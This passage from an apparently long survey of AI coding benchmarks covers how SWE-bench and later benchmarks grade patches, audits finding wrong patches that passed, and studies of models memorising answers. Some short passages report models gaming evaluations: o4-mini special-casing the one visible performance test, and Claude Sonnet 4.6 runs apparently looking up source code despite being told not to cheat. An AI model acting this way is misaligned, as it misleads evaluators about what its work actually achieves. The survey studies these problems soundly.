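The developers' tests, which are used to grade SWE-bench, score 72% on this measure, so on average more than a quarter of the lines in a fix get no extra testing from the tests that came with it. Those lines may still be correct, and the project's older tests may already run them, but a model could get some part of the change wrong without the new tests reaching it.

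SWE-agent with GPT-4 succeeded on 15.9% of the Lite tasks, and on 18.5% when prompted to run its tests before submitting. LIBRO, a system designed for reproducing bugs, succeeded on 14.1%. Without a scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 3.6% of tasks when it had to write its tests as a standard patch with exact line numbers, and on 9.4% when a looser format let it insert whole functions.

Models were no more likely to reproduce a bug they could fix than one they couldn't. SWE-agent fixed 50 of the 276 bugs, wrote successful tests for 44, and did both for 7. If the two abilities were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 8.

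A test that succeeds in SWT-Bench can still accept an incorrect patch. In the Django task from 2019, the gold patch returns early if the username or the password is missing. Suppose a model wrote a single test that omits the username and checks that no database query runs. The test would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, and it would run both of the added lines, so its change coverage would be 100%. But it would also pass on a patch that checks only for a missing username. SWT-Bench runs each test against one incorrect program (the original) and one correct one, so its results give little information about how the test would perform on other patches.

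Even rather weak tests proved useful for filtering fixes. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both a fix and tests for each issue, then kept only the fixes that passed all the tests SWE-agent had written. Of these, 47.8% were correct by SWE-bench's grading, more than twice the usual share. However, the filter kept only 20% of the correct fixes.

### New features and freelance jobs

A bug report normally concerns existing code. A new feature needs new functions, and the developers' tests call these by the names the developers chose. Rashid and colleagues say this rules out large structural changes as benchmark tasks, because the tests would call functions that a differently organised solution doesn't have.

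An AI model labeled 463 of the SWE-PolyBench tasks as feature requests. These were not clearly harder than bug fixes. Aider solved 15.1% of the feature requests and 13.8% of the bug fixes, a difference well within the margin of error, while Agentless solved 5.2% and 8.8%, respectively. However, the filter for newly created files had probably already removed many of the larger features. Two other benchmarks, FEA-Bench and FeatureBench, focus on features.

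Commit0 avoids the naming problem by supplying the names. It erases the contents of every function and class in 54 Python libraries and has the model fill them in. The score is the share of a library's original tests that pass. This is a fair test of programming, but the libraries' developers have already done the design.

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in 2025, takes its tasks from paid freelance jobs. It grades code with end-to-end tests, which operate the whole application as a user would, so they don't depend on the names of internal functions. In some tasks, the model chooses among several proposed implementations instead of writing code, and its answer is graded against the choice made by the original job's manager.

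### Making code faster

A benchmark for speed has to measure how much faster a patch makes a program, as well as check that the program still gives correct answers. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks based on changes that developers had made to speed up their software. Most come from two Python libraries, NumPy for numerical work (36 tasks) and pandas for data analysis (34), but about 60% of all the tasks require changes in a language other than Python, such as C.

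The researchers found the tasks by having a language model search project histories for commits that seemed to improve performance. A model then wrote performance tests for each commit. Each test times a realistic workload, such as generating text with a small language model, and checks that the output is the same before and after the change. The researchers kept commits that made several tests significantly faster, then reviewed them by hand.

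The model being tested receives the old code and one of the performance tests. Its patch must pass the output checks on all of the tests and be about as fast as the developers' version. For each test i, let rᵢ be the running time with the model's patch divided by the running time with the developers' patch. Over n tests, the model's relative speed is

S = n / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ),

and the task counts as solved if S is at least 0.95 and the outputs are right. In other words, the model's version may take about 5% longer than the developers', averaged over the tests.

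This average is the harmonic mean of the speedups, which keeps one very large speedup from offsetting a slowdown. Suppose a patch runs 1,000 times as fast as the developers' version on one test and a tenth as fast on another. Its relative speed would be 10 under the geometric mean, which earlier work used, but it is 0.2 under the formula above, so the patch fails.

Every model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in one attempt, and GPT-4o solved none. Claude 4.0 produced patches with correct outputs on 70% of tasks, so patches usually failed because the code was too slow. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini found an acceptable patch for about 15%. When Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini written plans that described the developers' optimisation, including which files to change, its score on a single attempt rose only to 5.7%, so finding the bottleneck was evidently not the only difficulty.

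Some of the patches were attempts to pass the one test the model could see. For a NumPy function, o4-mini added a shortcut that worked only when the input arrays had matching shapes, as they did in that test. The hidden tests caught this because they used other inputs. The hidden test for SymPy's kernS function uses only one input, so it would not catch a patch that works only for that input.

The models occasionally sped up the code more than the developers did. One model rewrote the code that reads image files so that it no longer decompressed every frame, while the developers had added only a simple check. GSO doesn't measure memory use or how easy the code is to maintain, and programmers often sacrifice one or both for speed. SWE-Perf, another benchmark from 2025, also tests how well models speed up real projects.

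### Rebuilding a program from its executable

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Meta, departs furthest from SWE-bench's original design. It gives the model a finished program and its user documentation, but none of its source code, and the model has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The model can use any programming language and organise the code however it likes. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

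The model can run the original program any number of times to see what it does, but file permissions prevent it from reading the program file, and it has no internet access. Blocking internet access makes cheating harder. In an experiment that allowed access, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs for cheating, mostly for looking up the source code, even though the prompt told the models not to cheat. The judges often disagreed with each other, so the exact figure is doubtful.

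The tests treat the original program's behavior as correct. Before the benchmark's release, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each program with full access to its source code. It tried many inputs and recorded the resulting text, exit codes and files. It also tracked which lines of source code its tests had run and kept writing tests for the lines they had missed.

The researchers next removed uninformative tests. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that verify only that the program exited without an error, as most of GenProg's libtiff scripts did. A trivial dummy program passed 18.5% of the tests written without this check and 3.7% of those written with it, and the researchers deleted the tests it still passed. They also deleted tests that the original program did not pass every time. The final benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

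Across a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests ran an average of 79.7% of the source lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own suites. Many of those suites consist of unit tests, so this was not a demanding comparison. Twelve projects had a dedicated suite for the program's outward behaviour. The generated tests covered more lines than the developers' tests on six of these projects and fewer on the other six, with the largest shortfall on the typesetting program Typst (66% against 85%). A line counts as covered once a test runs it, even if the test would not detect a mistake there.

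This design avoids false rejections better than that of any other benchmark in this section. Every expected result comes from running the original program, and the model can see it by running the same command. An audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented option. Yang and colleagues conclude that a program that fails is definitely incorrect. That is right if "correct" means behaving identically to the original, though a model that fixed a bug in the original would also fail any test that had recorded the bug. If m, the share of failing solutions that are right, is close to zero, the pass rate can only be too high.

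None of the nine models in the study passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for six programs (3%). Requiring every test to pass leaves little room for error. If a rebuilt program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the tests were independent, it would pass all of them only 46% of the time. Real tests are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration. In SWE-bench, by contrast, most of a task's tests already pass before the model has done anything.

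The models ended the session themselves in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs rather than running out of time, and GPT 5.4 typically did so after 17 commands. They might have got further with a scaffold that made them keep comparing their program with the original. All nine models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, so the 0% result is as of spring 2026.

The models' programs were shorter than the originals and had fewer files. Among those that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines of code in 3 files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Some of the missing code is probably missing functionality. The rest comes from differences in design, which the tests cannot detect. The tests also don't measure speed, so a program that took a hundred times as long as the original could pass.

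### Wider coverage, similar tests

The table puts these benchmarks beside the two from the previous section. The later score for the full SWE-bench comes from Rashid and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Date | Languages | Tasks | What decides a pass | Best first score | Latest score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Oct 2023 | Python | 2,294 | Developers' tests | 1.96% | 33.8% (Apr 2025) |
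| SWT-Bench | Jun 2024 | Python | 1,983 | Model's tests fail on old code, pass with gold patch | 18.5% (Lite) | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | Python | 500 | Developers' tests | 33.2% | 80.9% (Feb 2026) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Oct 2024 | JavaScript, TypeScript | 619 | Developers' tests, some with screenshots | 12.2% | – |
| Multi-SWE-bench | Apr 2025 | Seven, plus Python | 2,132 | Developers' tests | – | 52.7% (undated) |
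| SWE-PolyBench | Apr 2025 | Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python | 2,110 | Developers' tests | 14.1% | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Apr 2025 | Nine, without Python | 300 | Developers' tests | 43% | 96.6% (Nov 2026) |
| GSO | May 2025 | Mainly Python and C | 102 | Output checks and measured speed | Under 5% | – |
| ProgramBench | May 2026 | Any | 200 | Generated tests of behaviour | 0% | – |
| PolyCodeEval | Oct 2026 | Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ | 2,590 | Build and tests | – | – |

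The scores in different rows are not comparable, since the models, the scaffolds and the difficulty of the tasks all changed along with the language. But every row except GSO, which times the code, reports the same kind of measure, how often a set of tests gave the required results. The most recent, *PolyCodeEval* (Yang et al., 2026), takes tasks of four sizes from the same 58 projects, from a single function to a complete repository, and grades them all by building the code and running tests. Benchmarks graded little besides test results until late 2026, when some, such as FrontierCode, began to grade more.

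The move to new languages did not bring more thorough tests either. The median task in SWE-bench Multimodal has one fail-to-pass test, as in SWE-bench, but only 5 pass-to-pass tests, compared with 51 in SWE-bench. In 34 of the 41 SWE-bench Multilingual projects that Khandpur lists, the median task has one fail-to-pass test. For the web server Caddy, the median number of pass-to-pass tests is zero, so in at least half of its tasks a patch could break any existing feature that the fail-to-pass tests don't cover and still pass.

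## 2024 to 2025: the first audits of patches that passed

Program-repair researchers learned from systems such as GenProg to inspect the patches that pass. According to Martinez and Franch, software engineering papers on SWE-bench usually still separate correct patches from merely plausible ones, while papers written for AI researchers report only the pass rate. The public leaderboards also rely on the tests alone to check correctness. From 2024 on, several groups looked for wrong patches among those already counted as successes.

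### Reading 251 patches by hand

In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues published SWE-bench+, a manual audit of 251 patches that had passed the full SWE-bench. All of them came from SWE-agent with GPT-4, which led the leaderboard at the time. For 82 patches (32.67%), the issue or the comments below it already contained the solution. Another 78 (31.08%) were suspicious because the tests were too weak to show whether they were correct. Martinez and Franch quote a lower figure of 32 incorrect patches (12.75%), presumably because it leaves out some that were doubtful rather than plainly wrong.

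An issue that contains its own solution makes a task easier, but the resulting patch can still be correct. The Django ticket from 2019 ends with a proposed fix, and a model that copied it would have repaired Django. Some of the leaks may not have helped at all, since the model is given the text of the issue and may never have seen a fix mentioned only in a comment. So only the patches with weak tests are relevant to f, the share of passing patches that are wrong. SWE-bench+ puts f between 13% and 31%.

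Aleithan and colleagues removed both groups and reported that the pass rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. This overstates the drop. The 91 remaining patches are 3.97% of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks, but SWE-agent had passed 286 tasks and the audit covered only 251 of them, so the calculation seems to count the other 35 as failures. Removing only the suspicious 31% would leave a pass rate of about 8.6%. The audit also covered only one system, on a benchmark from which OpenAI had just discarded two-thirds of the tasks its reviewers read.

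### Test files that the harness left out

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) collected all 877 passing patches from three leading systems, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, on SWE-bench Verified.

The first audits began with a fault in the SWE-bench harness, which grades a patch by running only the test files that the original pull request changed. The pass-to-pass tests all come from those files, so a patch can break behavior tested in other files and still pass.

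Wang and colleagues ran all the available test files in each repository, once with the model's patch and once with the gold patch. They counted the model's patch as wrong if any test passed with the gold patch but failed with the model's. To exclude flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, they repeated the relevant tests 20 times with the gold patch. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as one that looks for spaces at the ends of lines.

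This check failed 68 of the 877 patches, or 7.8%. The last column of the table gives the results of a different check, PatchDiff.

| System | Passing patches | Fail other developer tests | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Flagged by PatchDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% | 97 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% | 72 |
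| **Total** | **877** | **68** | | | **260** |

One of the 68 is CodeStory's patch for django-13279, where the task was to make Django encode visitors' session data in an older format when a certain setting is "sha1". The patch passed the tests in the files that the pull request had changed, but it failed a test in another file that checks the function for reading the old format. The patch was apparently writing data that Django itself could not decode.

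These failures are hard to dispute because the patches broke tests that the project's developers wrote and still relied on. Each system could also have caught them before submitting its patch by running the extra test files, which were already in the repository it received.

### How PatchDiff tells two patches apart

A wrong patch that passes all of a project's tests must still behave differently from a correct gold patch on some input. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to search for such inputs. It skips any patch that is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.

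PatchDiff first chooses which functions to test. It runs the developers' tests on both versions of the program and, whenever a test reaches a function that the patch changed, records a call trace, which is the chain of function calls that led there. Suppose a test calls function A, A calls B, and B calls C, which the patch changed. PatchDiff chooses A, the first function in the chain that isn't part of a test file. The developers test A directly, so they probably have expectations about what it does, and a difference in its behaviour is more likely to matter than one that shows up only deep inside the program.

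PatchDiff keeps at most ten such functions, preferring those with the shortest chains because it's easier to work out how a change to C affects A when there is little code between them.

For each chosen function, PatchDiff gives GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, both patches, the relevant code and an example trace from each version. It prompts the model to reason about how the patches affect the function, then write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. The model writes ten test files per function. If some tests fail with both patches, the model gets two rounds to repair them.

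PatchDiff then discards tests that reach the changed code through some other function. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other. Wu and colleagues note that this rule requires consistent passes but accepts a single failure. A test that is flaky with only one of the patches could therefore get through.

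PatchDiff flagged 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Only 45 of these were among the 68 that failed the developers' tests, so the two checks mostly flagged different patches. The remaining 594 patches passed both checks.

Wang and colleagues also tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the patches. Neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found them in 56. This is weak evidence of the quality of the two generators' tests, because Pynguin produced a test file for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for 40.

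### Silencing a check instead of repairing it

CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714 shows how a wrong patch can pass the tests. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it builds them, but a programmer can switch this off with evaluate(False). According to the issue, creating the point (1, 2) with simplification off fails with an error that imaginary coordinates are not permitted.

The error comes from a check that uses im(a) to get the imaginary part of each coordinate a. For the number 1, this is 0, which Python treats as false, so the check does nothing. With simplification off, im(1) stays an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the check mistakes every number for an imaginary one.

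| Version | When SymPy raises the error |
|---|---|
| Original code | `a.is_number and im(a)` |
| CodeStory's patch | The same condition, but only if `evaluate` is true |
| Gold patch | `a.is_number and im(a).is_zero is False` |

The gold patch makes the check work whether simplification is on or off by raising the error only if the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch skips the check when simplification is off. Both patches allow the point (1, 2) to be created, which is what the issue asked for.

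With simplification off, PatchDiff's test tries to create the point (i, 1), which does have an imaginary coordinate. The gold patch raises the error, but CodeStory's patch creates the invalid point. The original code would also have rejected the point, so CodeStory's patch fixed one bug and introduced another.

Many of GenProg's deletions passed for much the same reason: no test needed the check to fire.

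### From 77 patches to an error rate of 11%

A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 flagged patches. One researcher judged each patch against the issue, the test results and the code, and consulted a second when unsure. They found 22 patches wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke existing behaviour, as in the SymPy case. Another 6 fixed only part of the problem. For instance, a patch for scikit-learn-14496 was supposed to let a setting take any fraction between 0 and 1, but some fractions still caused an error. Another 3 were wrong because of an unnecessary change. One of these, for django-15104, fixed the bug but also repeated a neighbouring line, which added the same item to a list twice. The last 2 contained plain programming mistakes. One included code to catch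 a type of error that the patch never defined. Python would detect this mistake only when it ran that line, and no test ran it.

The systems were more likely to do too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from something the model had added, and in only 4 from something it had left out. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

To estimate an error rate for all 877 patches, the researchers applied the share of wrong patches in the sample to all 260 flagged patches. They then added the 23 patches that had failed the developers' tests without being among the 260:

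(22/77) × 260 + 23 ≈ 97 wrong patches, and 97/877 ≈ 11%.

The paper gives the rate as 11.0%. Three systems attempted 500 tasks each, so 97 false acceptances in 1,500 attempts would raise the average pass rate by about 6.5 percentage points. The paper reports the inflation as 6.4 points in the body and 6.2 in the abstract.

This estimate assumes that wrong patches are as common among the 183 flagged patches outside the sample as among the 77 in it. Wang and colleagues put the sampling error at up to 9.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That is about 24 of the 260 flagged patches, so with sampling error alone, the true figure could be roughly 8% to 14% rather than 11%.

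Combining the two checks in a slightly different way gives a similar result. Half of the 22 wrong patches had already failed the developers' tests, which leaves 11 wrong patches among the other 66 in the sample. Applying that share to the 215 patches that only PatchDiff flagged gives about 36. Adding all 68 patches that failed the developers' tests brings the total to 104, or 11.8%.

The 11% figure depends far more on the 51 undecided patches. It counts all of them as right, along with the 594 patches that neither check flagged. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The study did not measure false rejections.

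### Misread logs and missing tests

For each project, the harness has a separate program, about 23 lines long on average, that searches the test log for certain patterns. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these programs often misread the logs.

In Django's logs, the name of a test sometimes appears on one line, with a description and the word "ok" on the next. The log reader took whatever came before "ok" as the name. In the task django-13710, it therefore recorded test_immutable_content_type under its description, "Regression for #9362". In another task, django-15278, it misread 55 pass-to-pass tests.

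These mistakes also affected the benchmark's lists of tests that a patch must pass, because the same log readers had produced the lists. A test missing from these lists can fail without changing the score.

Yu and colleagues wrote a better log reader, which changed the test lists for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 271 of the 500 in Verified. They then regraded patches from the public leaderboards, at this point using only the existing tests. In Lite, 64 patches that had counted as passes now failed, and in Verified, 79 did.

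UTBoost looks for tasks whose tests are too weak. It gives GPT-4o the issue, the developers' tests and an outline of the codebase. The model picks three files where new tests might belong, then functions or classes within them, and then specific lines. It writes 61 sets of tests per task, at an average cost of $1.60. UTBoost runs the new tests on the gold patch and on each model's patch. When the results differ, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

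The task seaborn-3010 is a simple example. Seaborn draws statistical charts, and the task is to make its curve-fitting function handle missing values in the x and y data. The original test covers only the case where both x and y have missing values. IBM's system wrote a patch that removes the missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the two lists no longer have the same length. This passes the original test but fails when a value is missing from x alone. The patch could also pair up values from different data points without raising an error, for example if x lacked its first value and y its second, because the lists would still have the same length.

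The new tests showed that the original tests were inadequate for 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks, or 36 different tasks in all. On these tasks, they rejected 170 of 599 previously passing patches in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.8%). These percentages cover only tasks with tests known to be inadequate, so they are much higher than the error rate for a whole benchmark.

| Passing patches found wrong | Lite | Verified |
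|---|---|---|
| With the better log reader alone | 64 | 79 |
| With the generated tests alone | 170 | 92 |
| With both | 176 | 169 |

The paper's headline figure of 345 wrong patches is the sum of the bottom row, so it includes the log-reading errors. It may also count some patches twice, because Lite and Verified share tasks. The two corrections overlap heavily in Lite. If the bottom row counts each patch once, the generated tests caught 58 of the 64 patches that the better log reader caught. In Verified, the two methods caught only 2 patches in common, and the log reader alone caught nearly half of the 169 wrong patches.

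The effect on scores was modest. The 176 wrong patches were about 5% of the roughly 3,450 that had passed across the 44 systems in the Lite comparison, and the average score fell by 1.2 percentage points. Yu and colleagues emphasise that 18 of the 44 rankings changed in Lite and 11 of 45 in Verified, but many of these systems were only a few tasks apart, and some were tied. At the top of the Verified leaderboard, Amazon's system lost seven patches and devlo's lost three, which turned Amazon's lead of 55.0% to 54.2% into a tie at 53.6%.

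One submission, OpenHands, appears in both UTBoost and the PatchDiff study. It scored 53.0% on Verified, with 265 passing patches. UTBoost's generated tests and log repairs together lowered the score to 51.8%, a loss of 6 patches. Running all the developers' tests, including those the harness never ran, lowered it from 53.0% to 49.2%, a loss of 19.

Neither audit can have found every flaw. UTBoost works only on tasks that at least one system has passed, and both audits used fairly weak models to write their tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used stronger tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches.

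### Different from the gold patch, or wrong?

PatchDiff and UTBoost both treat the gold patch as the standard, but a patch can differ from it and still be right.

Wang and colleagues' own sample gives the objection some support. In 2 of the 4 patches they judged right, the difference came from a change in the gold patch that was unrelated to the issue. In the other 2, PatchDiff's test used invalid input, for which the program has no defined behaviour. Wu and colleagues describe a similar result from older work on Java programs. Generated tests found differences in 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. On closer inspection, 10 of the 16 were wrong and the other 6 were false alarms.

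If every difference counted as an error, the three systems would lose an average of 17.3 percentage points, and LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands would shrink from 7.2 points to 2.2. These figures indicate how much is open to question, but they are not a reasonable estimate of the error rate. Adding all of PatchDiff's tests to the benchmark would also be a mistake, because some would be too strict.

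But the objection applies to some of the evidence more than the rest. The 68 patches that failed the developers' own tests broke behaviour that the projects already checked, and the gold patch only confirmed that those tests could still pass. Those failures give a minimum error rate of nearly 8% without anyone having to judge a difference. The errors that UTBoost found in the logs don't depend on generated tests either. The objection is strongest against the rest of the 11% estimate, which depends on the judgement of two researchers who don't maintain the projects.

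Of the patches they could decide about, 22 were wrong and 4 were right. The 51 undecided patches may not have the same ratio, because wrong patches were probably easier to settle, since one clear counterexample is enough.

The benchmark may contain no answer for many of the undecided cases. In matplotlib-25311, the issue reports that saving a chart to a file with Python's pickle tool causes an error, because the chart refers to a "canvas" object that pickle cannot save. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas on saving and leaves it empty on loading, which Wang and colleagues call a common way to handle such errors. With the gold patch, the canvas remains available after loading. The issue doesn't specify whether it should, although OpenAI's reviewers had judged the task sufficiently well specified. More tests can't settle such a question, but the project's maintainers could. For METR's later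 *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests.

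## 2025 to early 2026: models that had seen the answers

A correct patch is poor evidence of programming skill if the model learned the fix during training. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public repositories, and AI companies train their models on public code, so a model may have seen both the problem and the solution. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to find out what models had memorized and how much memorization raised their scores.

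### How fixes get into training data

A model can be trained on a fix without being trained on the benchmark. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that people assembling training data usually copy recent versions of repositories so that models learn current code. A recent copy of Django contains the fix for a bug reported in 2019, unless somebody has since rewritten that code. The researchers compared six bug-fixing benchmarks with The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. The collection included over 85% of the benchmarks' repositories, and more than half of the benchmarks' fixes were still in their projects' code.

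Contamination and weak tests are separate faults, and fixing one does not fix the other. The hidden test for SymPy's kernS function would be just as weak if it were new. ProgramBench's tests are far more thorough, but a model that could reproduce a program's source code from memory would pass them all. New tasks can also have unfair tests. *SWE-rebench V2* labels the known faults in its tasks, including tests that rely on names the request only implies.

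### Naming the file without seeing the project

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on questions that should be hard to answer without prior knowledge. In one test, the models got only the project's name and the issue text, and had to name a file that the gold patch edits.

In another test, the model received the issue and the file to be fixed, but the functions that the gold patch changes were cut down to their names, and the model had to write them. The score was the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also occur in the developers' fixed code.

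High scores alone would be weak evidence of memorization, because a good programmer can guess a file name from an error message. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on other sets of tasks. For each test, the table shows the model that scored highest on SWE-bench Verified tasks, which was OpenAI's o3 on the file test and Claude 4 Opus on the function test.

| Tasks | Number | Right file | Right file, no path or import in the issue | Overlap with fixed code |
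|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 200 | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |
| RefactorBench | 39 | 43% | 42% | 18.1% |
| SWE-bench C# | 75 | 30% | 18% | 16.4% |

The last two rows are weak comparisons. RefactorBench requests average 15 tokens, against 451 in Verified, so they contain far fewer clues. The C# tasks are in a different language. The seven other Python projects, which include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, are a better match because they are about as likely to be in the training data as those in Verified.

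Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized individual tasks and are also biased towards SWE-bench's 12 projects. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. Most of the drop in o3's score is between SWE-bench's own tasks and newer issues from the same projects. Its score is only four points lower again on issues from different projects, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the different projects (53%) than on the newer issues (46%).

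Memory is only one possible reason for the drop. OpenAI's reviewers had removed vague issues from Verified, which makes the right file easier to guess there. Projects also move and add files, so a model that learned Django's layout in 2023 would do worse on an issue from 2025 even if it had never seen any fixes.

The overlap scores have a similar weakness. A fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model that remembered only the faulty version would still score well. Liang and colleagues checked for this and found that the Claude models' code resembled the fixed version more than the faulty one, but only by a few percentage points. Only a small part of the overlap is therefore evidence that the models had seen the fix, while the rest is evidence that they knew the project's code.

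They also gave eight models the lines just before each change in the gold patch and prompted them to continue, without the issue or any description of the bug. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. This is the most direct of the three tests, but it has no comparison set, and some matches are probably short lines that a model could guess.

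### GPT-5 as interrogator

In February 2026, alongside the audit of faulty tests that led it to stop reporting Verified scores, OpenAI tested whether models could recite solutions. It used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model should not have been able to produce. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply and write the opening words of the other model's answer.

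After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come out, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to see whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in its own questions. OpenAI's staff then read the examples the company published.

The clearest example comes from Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 gave it nothing but a task ID, django-11099, and requested the full task text and the gold patch. The fix changes a pattern that decides which usernames Django accepts:

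```python
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'     # before
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'    # after
```

In Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so the old pattern accepted a username followed by a line break. `\Z` matches only at the very end. Gemini named the right file, made the change in both places where the pattern occurs and gave the correct line numbers. The question didn't describe the bug, so Gemini is very unlikely to have worked out the fix from the question alone.

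The other two published examples are less clear-cut. For the Django login task, GPT-5.2 produced the two lines that the gold patch adds but put them two lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name, where they would block some valid logins. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so any copy of Astropy from shortly before the fix would contain them. The question had also mentioned what the fix was meant to stop.

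### A parameter that the request never mentions

The hidden tests for django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`. The request doesn't explicitly ask for it, so a model could write a sensible solution with a different parameter name and fail.

GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and said that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1, and OpenAI takes this as a sign that GPT-5.2 had information from Django's release notes. The task uses a version of the repository from before those notes existed.

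Here, remembering the notes can help a model's sound solution pass a test that might otherwise have rejected it over a name. The model's own score may become more accurate, but the comparison with other models becomes less reliable, because an equally capable model that had never read the notes would probably fail.

This example comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. OpenAI does not say how many of the 31 solutions depended on memory. If all of them did, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of GPT-5.2's score.

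Later scores suggest that models now pass many such tests. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reports that Claude Opus 5 solves about 97% of Verified, which leaves roughly 16 failures. OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in at least 82 tasks, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least about 66 of them. It may have remembered what the tests require, or become better at guessing what a project's developers would do. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too quick to call some tasks impossible.

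### How many points memory adds

OpenAI's examples show that the three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but they do not measure how much this adds to a score. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks received each rating, and it did not compare pass rates on tasks that a model could and could not recall.

A model that remembers a task's answer may also be able to solve the task without it. Gemini 3 Flash, which reproduced the username fix from memory, scored 57.6% in the December 2025 results of SWE-rebench, a leaderboard that keeps adding new tasks. The larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.5%, and Google had also reported a higher score for Flash than for Pro on Verified.

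*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a measurement by disguising the projects. Its software rewords the issue, renames the project's files, classes and functions (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reorders the code within files, and rewrites the code near the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same. The bug and the hidden tests stay the same, and the software translates the model's patch back into the original names before grading.

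| Model | Original | Renamed only | Fully disguised | Total drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop is probably larger than it would be on all 500. Rewording the issue made no difference to two of the three models tested on it and lowered the third's score by two points. The new names caused most of the drop. The models used over 80% of their extra steps to find their way around the project. On one Django task, an agent submitted the same patch both times, but took 37 steps in the original project and 217 in the disguised one.

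The disguise might lower scores by making the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after its release, and it scored 17.27% with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks. Losing a quarter of them, the proportion the model lost on Verified, would mean about five fewer successes, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The number of steps is better evidence, because it rose by 76% on Verified and by only 8% on the new tasks.

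So familiarity with the projects seems to add roughly 6 to 11 points to the scores of the three models tested on all of Verified. That is not the same as having memorised the answers. A developer who had worked on Django for years would also slow down if somebody renamed everything in it, and few people would call that knowledge cheating.

Wu and colleagues' BenchChecker first tests whether a model can complete distinctive snippets from a project, which would suggest that the project was in its training data. It then checks whether the task's fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, and removes the task if it was. On the Verified tasks expected to take one to four hours, this lowered the scores of the ten best submissions by more than 20% of their original value.

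That band has only 42 tasks, and developers later rewrote or removed the fixes for most of those that remain after filtering. Code that needs rewriting may well be harder to repair in the first place. The effect also shrank over time, from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. Wu and colleagues take this to mean newer models rely less on memory.

### Benchmarks that keep collecting tasks

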